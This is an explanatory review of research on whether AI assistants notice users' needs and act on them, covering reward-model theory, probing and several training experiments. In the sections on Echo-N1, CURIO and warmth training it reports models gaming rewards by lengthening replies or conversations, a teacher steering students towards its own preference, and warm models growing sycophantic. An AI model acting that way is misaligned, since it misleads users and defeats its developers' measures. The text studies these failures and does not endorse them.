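It is less certain that the model represents its need for a tool. Long sums are harder than short ones, and a probe could learn to predict mistakes from signs of length or difficulty even if the model never uses those signs to decide whether to call a calculator. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in its text, but they don't compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Steering along the direction for calling a tool corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions, so that direction affects what the model does. They report no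 such test for the direction for need, and they describe the evidence for it as correlational.

The models' yes-or-no answers about whether they needed a tool matched the real need poorly. Asking also changed whether they then called a tool in 18% to 49% of cases, whereas using a probe doesn't affect their behaviour.

Other studies found similar signals. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on six models could usually distinguish questions a model would get wrong without a tool from those it would get right, before the model had written anything. Given one question of each kind, the probes ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traced the decision to a specific direction. The surrounding instructions gave the models a tendency to call a tool, and some requests then suppressed it. An action can therefore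 start from a default that has little to do with the need, much as Kwon's smaller models tended to offer feedback.

### Probing for the voucher bug

A developer could look for the shop owner's second bug in the same way. They would collect checkout files with and without a double discount, written in many styles, and record the activations while the assistant reads a request to fix only the crash. The probe would have to detect the bug in styles left out of its training, and do it better than a classifier given only the text of the code. If it succeeded on files where the assistant didn't mention the bug, the developer would know that the assistant hadn't failed to warn the owner simply because it lacked the information.

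The developer could then take the files where the assistant does mention the bug, remove the direction the probe found from the model's activations, and see whether the mentions stop. If they did, and removing random directions didn't stop them, the warnings would depend on that information. Outside testers can't run this experiment on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude without access to their activations, which is one reason nearly all the probing studies use small open models.

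## What reward models score

In ordinary training, the reward model scores only the reply, so the model gets no credit for detecting a need, even when a probe can show that it did. If two assistants send the same reply, they get the same score, even if one understood what the person wanted and the other guessed.

Luck should matter less over thousands of conversations, because an assistant that guesses what people need would often be wrong. But this helps only if the reward model gives lower scores to replies that don't suit the person, and with the usual training data it may not.

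### Learning from pairs of replies

Statisticians call the formula that turns a gap between two scores into a judge's likely choice the Bradley-Terry model. To train a reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, starting from the judges' choices and looking for scores that would explain them. Each comparison adds a penalty:

penalty = ln(1 + e^−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))

The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scored the chosen reply two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty. When judges disagree about a pair, no scores can fit every choice, and the penalty is lowest when the model correctly predicts the share of judges who prefer each reply.

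Since only gaps count, adding ten points to every reply to a message would change no prediction.

### Seventy people who want criticism

Suppose 100 people share a draft, and 70 want criticism while 30 want recognition. Raters are split the same way, and each chooses the response they would want. Criticism wins 70% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than recognition. Because the model has no information about who wants which, it gives criticism the same lead for all 100 people.

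The table gives recognition a score of 0 and criticism 0.85. For comparison, it includes a reward model that has access to each person's wish and gives a reply 1 point if it fits that wish and 0 if it doesn't.

| What the assistant does | People who get what they want | Average score, wish unknown | Average score, wish known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises everyone | 70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Praises everyone | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
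| Gives each person what they want | 100 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Under the blind reward, an assistant gains nothing by telling the two groups apart and loses a quarter of a point by acting on the difference. Training on this reward could therefore teach an assistant that reads people well to stop using what it notices. Something similar happened in CURIO, a training experiment in which a reward that did not account for the user made personalisation worse.

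Reinforcement learning can also turn a modest lead into a near-total one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the usual method, in the ideal case, multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. An assistant that began by criticising half the time would end up criticising 70% of the time if β were 1, and 99% if β were 5.

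The choice of raters affects what a reward model learns. If the people who shared the drafts also rate the replies, the model can learn that someone who mentions a birthday present tends to choose recognition. If strangers rate the replies by their own taste, the birthday has no connection with their choices, so the model learns to ignore that clue in the message.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce several raters' judgements to a majority vote and discard the split as noise. This makes the minority even harder to see. With three raters per pair, criticism would win 78% of the majority votes in this example, and its lead would grow to 1.29.

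### Broad approval and strong need

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the wish for recognition. The paper proves that, given enough comparisons, a reward model of this type ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each reply by its average chance of beating another reply.

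This rule can favour a reply that few people want most. Suppose the assistant could also mix a little praise with a little criticism. Of 100 people, 45 most want criticism, 35 most want recognition and 20 most want the mixture. Everyone in the two larger groups ranks the mixture second, and the other 20 split evenly between criticism and recognition as their second choice. The mixture wins 60% of its comparisons, criticism 50% and recognition 40%. An assistant trained on these scores would send everyone the mixture. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones. A bland reply is also attractive for an assistant because it requires no knowledge of the person.

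Comparisons also record which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

The same could happen with the drafts. If unwanted criticism did 5 points of harm and unwanted praise did 1, criticising everyone would do an average of 1.5 points of harm per person and praising everyone only 0.7. The raters would still split 70 to 30, and criticism would still score higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply from such comparisons alone. A developer therefore generally can't use a reward model trained this way to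 find out how bad a missed need is compared with needless help, which Horvitz's threshold for helping depends on. However, the ranking usually does match the average benefit when the random variation in people's judgements is similar for every reply.

Their own method gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. From the text, the model could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness choices and 77% for the harmlessness choices, but only 53% for the two together, so the method detected the conflict. When each reply was scored near the bottom of its range, one version of the model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on 13% of trick prompts, down from 32%.

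When someone shares a draft, a wide range would be a useful sign that the assistant should find out more. But scoring replies by the bottom of the range would mostly reward those that nobody hates, which would bring back the bland mixture.

### Lasting wishes and passing noise

A 70–30 split among raters can mean that people have different wishes, or that everyone is undecided and leans slightly towards criticism. The assistant should tell people apart only in the first case, because in the second they don't differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two replies can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many a developer collects. A developer also can't tell from them how many raters had no preference and picked a reply only because they had to.

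Asking raters to judge the same pair twice helps separate lasting preferences from indecision. In the example, two different raters disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If everyone has a fixed wish, raters will never contradict their own earlier choice. If everyone is undecided, they will contradict it 42% of the time too. The difference between how often raters disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves measures how much of the split is lasting. Letting raters answer "neither" or "it depends" shows how many had no clear preference.

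Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data and assumed that a rater's two answers are independent. But people may remember and repeat their earlier answer, which would make passing moods look like lasting wishes.

Other researchers propose collecting different kinds of data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater from their preferences requires rankings of three or more replies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that give each reply an average score and a spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of either number, but adding estimates of how likely each reply is to meet two set standards can. All of these methods give a developer more information about the disagreement among raters, but not about what the person now talking to the assistant wants.

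### The same reply for seven kinds of user

One could instead give the reward model a description of the user. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tested how such a description affects three reward models' scores. GPT-4o answered 127 questions without any information about the user. The reward models scored each answer seven times, once with no description of the user and once with each of six psychological profiles, which the researchers had derived from Reddit posts. One profile describes an anxious person with little confidence, and another describes a driven, assertive person.

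The table shows how far each profile moved the scores from those given with no profile, in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user | Range over all six profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

The scores from two of the three models shifted by more than one standard deviation, a large shift for an unchanged answer. Harry and colleagues emphasise that a user's distress raises the score in one model and lowers it in the others. They conclude that an assistant trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable people, while one trained with Skywork would learn the opposite.

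The results don't support that conclusion. Within each model, every profile moved the scores in the same direction, and in DeBERTa and Skywork the distressed and driven profiles moved them by almost the same amount. The scores from these two models seem to have shifted mainly because a long psychological description was included. Scoring the answers with an equally long description of something irrelevant would test this.

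Changing the score of every reply by the same amount also makes no difference to what an ideally trained assistant learns. If Skywork scores every reply to a distressed user one point lower, the same reply still scores highest. To find out what an assistant would learn from training, the researchers would have needed to score at least two answers to each question, perhaps a reassuring one and a direct one, and check whether the higher-scoring answer changed with the user.

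The test assumes that the same answer should get the same score whoever receives it. Harry and colleagues compare this to not marking a teacher down for having struggling students. But they designed 50 of their questions so that an anxious person and a confident one should get different guidance, and scores shifted more on those questions. A generic answer may in fact suit one of them better than the other. In the draft example, the reward model that knows each person's wish would fail this test, although it is the only one there that rewards noticing.

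A reward model's score for a reply may depend on what the person needs, but the same reply should get the same score for any two people with the same need, whatever their personality or background.

Harry and colleagues also report that assistants are "state-blind", because three language models gave similar answers under all six profiles. However, the prompt told the models to answer as the person in the profile. The result shows that the models played the six characters too much alike, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat six different users.

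### A judge that infers the user's state

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, whose reward depends on the user but requires no supplied profile. A second language model, acting as judge, reads the conversation, writes down what it infers about the user's character and present state, and decides whether the chatbot's reply suits that user better than a middling reference reply. The chatbot earns a point only if the judge prefers its reply.

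They considered having people rate the replies, but expected raters to drift towards their own preferences, as the raters of the drafts do. They also didn't trust users' general statements about what they like, because someone who usually enjoys enthusiasm may want calm, practical advice in a bad week.

This design directly rewards only how the chatbot acts. The judge compares responses using its own reading of what the user wants, and the chatbot never has to state what it thinks the user wants. Noticing now helps the chatbot, since it would lose the comparison if it praised someone who wanted criticism. But if the judge misreads a user, training will reward the chatbot for misreading them in the same way.

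The largest version of the judge was right in 93.3% of comparisons like those in its training data, but in only 69.0% when a different model had written the replies. Assistants write new kinds of replies during training, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

Even an accurate judge can be easy to game. Zhang and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on the same choices, and it scored 98.0% and 78.3% on the two tests. When they used it to train a chatbot, the replies grew longer until they reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training data had usually been longer, so the reward model had learned to favour length. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. The judge that reasons about the user was harder to game in the same training. Another judge, which rewarded replies for sounding human without taking the conversation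 into account, led the chatbot to sound natural but ignore logic.

An AI evaluator preferred Echo-N1 to the original Qwen model in 79.9% of comparisons. On the Echo-N1 team's own test of memory, common sense and consistency, the model's score fell from 45.5 to 34.6, mostly because of an earlier training stage in which it imitated example conversations.

### Scoring with a summary of the user

A reward model can also learn about a user from their past. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train two models together in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. One model writes a short summary of the user, and the other, the reward model, uses that summary to score replies. The summariser is rewarded when its summary helps the reward model predict what the user chose.

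The method therefore has a separate training signal for noticing, much as AssistanceZero had for predicting the builder's plan. People can also read and correct the resulting user model. The project's page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, reports a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalised reward model. When GPT-4o received the summaries, its replies won 72% of comparisons with its ordinary replies.

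A summary can help predict choices without describing what the person wants, for example by recording which topics they ask about. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found evidence of such shortcuts in reward models that read a user's past comparisons directly. The past comparisons raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues then swapped the labels in those comparisons, so that the replies the user had chosen appeared as rejected. The models should have reversed their predictions, but on average they kept 86% of the ones they had originally got right, which showed that they were largely ignoring what the user had preferred.

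Wang and colleagues slightly adjusted the reward model's weights for each user, based on which replies that user chose, and improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points. They didn't test written summaries, but a developer could easily run the same check by reversing a user's choices and seeing whether the summary reverses too.

A summary of someone's habits may also miss what they need today. For example, somebody who nearly always wants criticism may still not want criticism of a birthday present for their mother. In the Reddit posts that Harry and colleagues analysed, about 73% of the variation in psychological profiles was between posts by the same person, though that figure includes measurement error.

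### Separate marks for understanding and action

A rubric can score noticing and acting separately within one reward. *Kardia-R1* (2025) trains a model to write out its understanding of the user, its reasoning, the user's emotion and finally a reply. One third of the reward is for following this format, one third for naming the right emotion, and one third for the quality of the reply, as judged by another language model.

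Because the parts are added together, success in one can make up for failure in another. A model that followed the format, correctly wrote "anxious" and then gave useless advice would still get two thirds of the reward. Saxena and colleagues found that a model could be nearly perfect at naming emotions yet use the same kind of information badly. A developer could instead multiply the scores for noticing and acting, so that a useless reply got no reward. But a model that is bad at both would then rarely get any reward, and would have little to learn from.

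Expressing concern is an obvious way to game any score for understanding. "You must be exhausted" sounds attentive, but an assistant could say it to everybody. The scoring method in *MetaRubric* (2026) would help, although its instructions concern factual content, not empathy. For each requirement, the judge separately scores whether the reply addresses the point, whether what it says is correct, and whether the evidence supports it. The shop owner has been up since four, so the remark has some support in her case. If a user had mentioned nothing like that, the remark would get credit only for addressing the point.

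Another safeguard is to score replies in pairs. A developer could send an assistant the same draft twice, once from someone who wants criticism and once from someone who wants recognition. The developer would reward the assistant only for how much better each reply suits its own sender than the other reply would, so concern that appears in both replies would earn nothing. The assistant might learn to exaggerate the difference, with harsh criticism for one person and gushing praise for the other, so the developer would still need to score each reply's quality.

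The scoring criteria may also need to change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a user may first need reassurance, then understanding, and later practical guidance, while most rubrics keep the same priorities throughout. An assistant trained on a fixed rubric can keep earning reward for reassurance after the user is ready to discuss what to do.

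### Training an assistant to sound caring

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured the effects of training models to display concern. They took real conversations with chatbots, had a language model rewrite the replies to be warmer, and trained five models on the results. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the rewriting instructions, which called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings and required every factual detail to stay the same.

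The warm models nevertheless gave wrong answers more often. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the increase was 11.9 points. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to agree with users who were wrong. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

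As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, neutral rewrites of the same replies. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. Shorter replies explain little of the increase either. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics.

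The warm models therefore seem to have kept most of their knowledge. They evidently detected users' sadness, since their answers changed when a user was sad, but they responded badly, becoming more likely to tell a sad user something false. Such a reply might score highly on a rubric that rewards only recognising and acknowledging feelings.

The study trained its models to imitate warm replies and didn't use a reward model, so it doesn't show how often reward models cause this problem. But developers can use its method to check for the problem. They can take questions with known answers and add one sentence that expresses sadness and another that states a false belief. Then they can see whether the reward model scores a kind reply that agrees with the belief higher than an equally kind reply that corrects it.

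## Training one property while the other is held fixed

To show that training has changed only noticing or only acting, a developer has to measure both before and after. A better overall result isn't enough, because an assistant that finds more voucher bugs will report more of them even if its policy for reporting them stays the same. That result would show that noticing helps an assistant act well, which is hardly in doubt, but not whether a developer can change one without the other.

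Very few experiments include all the necessary measurements. One by Saxena and colleagues comes close. Brief weight updates raised Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour while its accuracy at naming mental states stayed at about 99%, although that score had almost no room to rise.

### Paying a teacher to learn about the student

CURIO is a training method that rewards an assistant for finding out about the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tested it on a language model that plays a teacher and explains a topic, such as the circulatory system, to a simulated student. The student prefers either stories or hands-on activities, and the teacher isn't told which. At the end of the conversation, a reward model gives the teaching a score that doesn't depend on the student's preference.

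CURIO adds a second reward after every turn. A separate language model, the classifier, reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of each preference. The teacher earns any increase in the probability of the true one:

reward for a turn = *p*(true preference) after the turn − *p*(true preference) before it

If the classifier starts at 50% and the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, the answer might raise the estimate to 90%, for a reward of 0.4. Asking again would add almost nothing. Another version rewards the increase in the logarithm of the probability, so going from 10% to 20% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. The classifier's weights never changed during training, so any improvement in its guesses came from what the teacher said and what the student revealed in response.

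After about 10,000 training steps, the teacher had begun to ask about the student's preference in its first message. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared its conversations with those of a teacher trained without the extra reward, and judged the CURIO teacher better adapted to the student in 75% of comparisons, or 74% for the logarithmic version. Most of the gain came from students who wanted stories. The CURIO teacher won 94% of comparisons with those students and 56.5% with students who wanted activities. The teacher without the extra reward probably leaned towards activities already, so students who wanted them had less to gain.

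The judge also compared the general quality of the conversations, without information about the student's preference. The CURIO teacher won only 40% of these comparisons, while the logarithmic version won 57.5%.

Both the teacher's questions and its lessons changed, so the training didn't affect noticing alone. The training may even have rewarded suitable lessons directly, because the classifier reads the teacher's messages as well as the student's. A teacher who tells a story to a student who likes stories may raise the classifier's estimate further. Showing the classifier only the student's messages would make that less likely.

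### Why the best policy should stay the same

An extra reward can distract an assistant from its job. Wan and colleagues chose theirs because of a theorem about "reward shaping", which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 and Eck and colleagues extended in 2013 to problems with hidden information. Let φ be any function of the assistant's belief *b*, such as the probability it gives to the truth, and let γ be a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If the bonus for each turn is

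γφ(new *b*) − φ(old *b*)

then the best policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it.

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses. The first turn adds γφ(*b*₁) − φ(*b*₀). The second adds γ²φ(*b*₂) − γφ(*b*₁), so the two terms in *b*₁ cancel. After *T* turns, the total is γ^*T*φ(*b*_*T*) − φ(*b*₀). In an endless interaction, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second depends only on the starting belief, which no policy can change. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus, but a useful question is rewarded immediately, which can make learning faster.

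Real conversations end, however, and the rewards that Wan and colleagues list leave out the discount, so the total bonus is the final probability minus the starting one. If the classifier starts at 50%, a teacher who ends with it at 95% earns 0.45, and one who ends with it at 50% earns nothing. To keep the theorem's guarantee, a developer would have to subtract the final φ from the reward when the conversation ends.

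The guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged may not be desirable here. Without the bonus, the best policy gains little by adapting to the student, as with the blind reward for the shared drafts. The same would be true of a perfectly trained teacher if the guarantee held. The improvement in personalisation must therefore have come from training that stopped short of the best policy, or from a bonus that changed which policy was best. The guarantee is more reassuring when the main reward already depends on what the person needs.

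### Long lessons and persuaded students

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher after every turn with the classifier's probability itself, minus the 50% expected from guessing. With the classifier at 90%, the teacher earns 0.4 for every further turn, so ten turns earn 4 points. Under the original version, it could never earn more than 0.5 per conversation. Teachers trained on the new reward learned to prolong conversations. In one example, the teacher found out at once that the student liked stories, then proposed story after story about bookish animals without reaching a school subject. The judge preferred the quality of the logarithmic version's conversations to that of this version's in 81% of comparisons.

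Another reward rose with the classifier's certainty about a student's preference, whether or not the classifier was right. A classifier that gives 95% to the wrong preference is as certain as one that gives 95% to the right one, so the teacher could earn the reward by making every student look the same. The teacher trained with this reward pushed hands-on activities. It won 96% of the personalisation comparisons against the ordinary teacher for students who wanted activities, but only 0.5% for those who wanted stories.

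In one of this teacher's conversations, a student mentions loving stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and suggests building experiments, and the student then agrees that doing things is the best way to learn. Horvitz's hidden advisers had produced misleading evidence in the same way by accident, but this teacher was rewarded for it. It won 65% of the quality judge's comparisons with the ordinary teacher, more than any other version did, so a developer who checked only quality would have chosen it.

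### Rewarding an accurate list of what is missing

A developer could also make the assistant write down what it believes and reward it for being right. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Not Every User Says It All*, with agents that make bookings or handle requests from a shop's customers. A language model plays the user, and a program replaces some of its sentences with the word "inaudible" before the agent reads them. The simulated user's record of the conversation still includes every detail, so the agent has to realise what it has missed.

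Masking 40% of the sentences reduced a trained agent's success at booking tasks from 85.5% to 74.6%. Several attempts to fix this by helping the agent notice missing information failed. In early experiments, the accuracy of the agent's written account was unrelated to whether an attempt succeeded, and rewarding accuracy lowered the agent's training reward. Telling the agent which details were missing did not make it act on them. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask for information about five times as often after a masked turn, but raised success by only 1.9 points for an untrained agent and lowered it by 1.2 points for a trained one. By comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning added 16.8 points.

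The agents sometimes needed to ask for missing details. Bao and colleagues replayed 150 conversations from a point where masking seemed to have removed a detail. A single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking whenever something was masked. The agents were also poor at noticing which details were missing, since they listed as missing about half of the details they had already received.

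This is good evidence that more information about a need doesn't always lead to better action. It's weaker evidence about training an agent to notice needs, because a reward for accuracy tests such training only if the reward makes the agent's account more accurate.

The method that Bao and colleagues eventually adopted, STAGPO, uses the written account without rewarding its accuracy. In the usual kind of training, an agent attempts the same task several times, and every turn in an attempt gets the same credit for the outcome. A well-timed question and a pointless repeat of a failed search can therefore earn equal credit. STAGPO finds turns in different attempts where the agent's account describes the same situation, with the same details known and the same action pending. It then adjusts each turn's credit:

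credit for a turn = credit for the whole attempt + (this attempt's discounted outcome − average for that situation) / spread of outcomes

When trained with masked users, the smaller model reached 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with the usual method. This 4.8-point lead could be noise, since three runs of the same set-up differed by up to 6.1 points, although STAGPO came first at every level of masking for both models on the booking tasks. If the gain is real, the agent's account of the need helped it learn how to act.

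### Attaching a second agent

A developer can leave an assistant's weights unchanged and add a second system that notices what users need. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for programming. One agent writes the software and can at any point consult a second agent, which keeps notes on the user's goals, habits and preferences from past sessions.

They tested the coding agent with and without the second agent on 500 real software problems, each rewritten as a vague request from a simulated developer. The simulated developers had 15 different profiles, based on recordings of real sessions, and each came with a history of 20 sessions. A terse developer might answer only one question and refuse to continue if the agent asked too many at once. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 18.1% of the problems alone and 59.7% with the second agent. (The paper's introduction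 gives 13.5% and 57.4%.) On another set of ambiguous requests, without the personal histories, adding the second agent raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%.

Access to the user's history wasn't enough by itself. With an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, letting the coding agent search past sessions lowered its success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a small trial on 100 problems, a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent that managed both the code and the user's history solved 27%. Zhou and colleagues think that doing both overloaded it. Separating the two jobs therefore seems to be good engineering, at least for these models.

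The experiment held the coding agent's weights fixed, but the second agent supplied more than beliefs about the developer. It also told the coding agent what to do, with suggestions such as keeping edits small or adding tests. A purer test would give the coding agent only a description of the developer. Knowing the developer's habits helped a lot, even though the tests for success check whether the code works, not whether it suits the developer. Much of that gain probably came from knowing how to get information out of the developer.

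The simulated developers also rated the pair more highly, at 3.62 out of 5 against 2.57, but some of this difference had little to do with success. In 21.5% of cases, the pair failed to solve the problem but still got a high rating, compared with 8.8% for the coding agent alone. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and found that the simulated developers had rewarded clear reasoning and good communication.

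In a separate study, 17 professional developers used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% with changes. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they would have accepted generic suggestions almost as often.

### Adding motives to an agent

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAWN, a system that uses real people's behaviour to infer their motives. It records their screens for several days, groups observations that seem related and looks for a motive that would explain them. One participant had been checking his Instagram likes, his rank in coding competitions and other people's salaries. The system inferred that he judged himself by external measures, a connection he hadn't made.

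For each of 35 tasks from 12 people, one version of the agent proposed actions based on inferred motives, and another proposed actions based on facts about the task. Participants rated 140 proposals from 1 to 7. Proposals based on motives averaged 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those based on facts. Both types averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

The motives seem to have changed which needs the agent addressed without making its proposals any more useful in the moment, a difference that a single rating of helpfulness would hide. But the study involved no training, and the improvement may be specific to tasks like these, because the system had picked tasks where it expected personal knowledge to help. Participants also rated proposals rather than completed work. When the agents carried out a sample of the proposals, they completed 72% of them, with an average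 quality of 3.78 out of 7.

Inferring motives also risks inferring too much. DAWN told one man that cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed that the tension existed but didn't see it as a problem, though he briefly wondered whether he cooked too much.

A system can also switch between policies while keeping the same way of forming beliefs. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maintains a list of needs a distressed user might have. After each message, it updates the probability of each need based on how likely a language model playing a person with that need would be to write the message. It scores possible replies on *U*, how differently people with those needs would react, and *K*, how closely the reply matches its stored advice. It picks the reply with the highest *U* − *K*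 when it is gathering knowledge, and the highest *K* + *U* when it is meant to help. The weights and the method of updating beliefs stay the same, although the two policies will draw out different evidence.

### Training replies on needs the teacher can see

The reverse approach supplies what the assistant would otherwise have to notice and trains how it responds. In *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini plays a user and keeps a hidden record, updated every turn, of that user's goals, mood, concerns and trust in the assistant. The same model plays an assistant, called the Oracle, that reads the record before replying. A smaller student model then learns to imitate the Oracle's replies from the conversation and a general description of the user, without ever seeing the hidden record.

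The training data contain 3,312 examples from these dialogues and 4,932 questions and answers about the users. To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on each part alone and on both together. In the table, two results measure the quality of written replies, one measures how well the model chooses the best of four options for a user, and one is the average of three tests of reasoning about what characters believe and will do.

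| Training | Choosing an option | Reasoning about characters | Writing replies (PrefEval) | Writing replies (PersonaMem-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 33.9% |
| Dialogues only | 24.8% | 46.3% | 66.0% | 45.8% |
| Questions only | 38.6% | 52.3% | 22.7% | 31.7% |
| Both | 37.5% | 57.1% | 65.4% | 45.6% |

Training on questions improved both multiple-choice answers and reasoning but made written replies slightly worse. Training on dialogues greatly improved the replies and raised reasoning scores by nearly six points, but left multiple-choice accuracy near chance. This experiment comes closest to training attentiveness and responsiveness separately.

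However, the results may reflect a difference in format rather than a separation between noticing and acting. About 2,000 of the training questions used the same four-option format as the test, so the model may have learned how to handle that format. Writing a reply that respects a preference also requires noticing the preference, so a model trained on dialogues may have improved at both when writing without the improvement showing in a multiple-choice test. The two parts of the training data also differ in size.

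After training on the full data, OLMo-3-7B's replies suited users better, but its reasoning about invented characters got worse. Its PrefEval score rose from 52.5% to 79.1%, while its accuracy on the BigToM test fell from 30.2% to 22.0% for characters' beliefs and from 59.2% to 52.2% for their actions. A model gets credit on BigToM only if it is right both when the character knows the truth and when they don't, so it can't do well by always assuming ignorance, as it could on SimpleToM. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B improved on both PrefEval and BigToM, so the relationship depends on the model.

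Wang and colleagues did not train a student on replies from an assistant that could not see the hidden record. The students might have improved just as much by imitating any good replies to users with detailed backgrounds.

A teacher that sees everything may also be a poor model for a student that doesn't, because the student learns the average of the Oracle's replies over every hidden state that fits what the student can see. Suppose 100 people share drafts and give no hint that 70 want criticism and 30 want recognition. The Oracle gives each of them the right reply. A student that imitates it perfectly will criticise at random 70% of the time and offer recognition the other 30%, which suits only 58 people (49 who want criticism and 9 who want recognition). Criticising everyone would suit 70, and asking first could suit all of them. But the Oracle can already see what each person wants and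 has no need to ask, so the student may see few examples of asking.

### Training a model to act on its own reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also target the gap between what a model works out and what it does. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this "knowing-doing gap" in a game with several buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own hidden average, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A standard rule for playing well gives each button a value:

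value = average payment so far + √(1 / number of presses)

The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for a button nobody has pressed, so a player following the rule tries every button once before settling on any of them.

Gemma2 27B, instructed to use this rule, identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time and pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). These two choices differ only while some button remains untried, so the gap comes largely from the model not trying new buttons. When the researchers had the model try each button once at the start, it played almost as well as the rule.

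The researchers then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 on the rewards from the game. Both versions scored closer to the best possible play, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. An extra point for each new button raised the share the smaller version tried from 50% to 70%.

These results show that training improved play, but not that it made the models better at acting on the same knowledge. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap in the largest model but trained the two smaller ones. The training also rewards a correct calculation and good use of it equally, because both lead to better presses.

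In another experiment, which isolates action better, they trained the smallest model to imitate an expert player, once from the expert's presses alone and once from the presses with the calculations written out. Both versions played about as well as the expert. So in this game, a model can learn to act well without practising the written reasoning that is supposed to guide it.

*PaperGuide* (2026) trained a model to work as an agent that reads scientific papers, then measured both halves in a similar game with three buttons. The trained model calculated the right button in 16.5% of steps, against 13.7% for the untrained model, and pressed it in 50.3% of those steps, against 41.6%. Its calculations were still usually wrong. Multiplying the rates shows that the share of steps with both a correct calculation and the right press rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Better calculations alone would have raised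 this share to 6.9%, so slightly more than half of the gain came from acting on correct calculations more often.

A model can act better without having better information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's moves through a small grid before and after it reasoned in writing. Reasoning reduced the loss from acting against its apparent belief from 0.47 to 0.27, although a probe then read the model's position less accurately. The position might just have become harder for the probe to read, and the experiment involved no training.

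### Training on the voucher bug

A developer could directly test whether the two properties can be trained separately by using four copies of one assistant. The first would train on finding bugs in checkout files, with a reward for correct lists and a penalty for invented bugs. The second would train on requests that already describe the bug, with a reward for handling it as the owner would want. Some owners would want to hear about it, some would have given permission to fix it, and others would have a colleague working on it. The third copy would get both kinds of training, and the fourth would get the same amount of irrelevant training.

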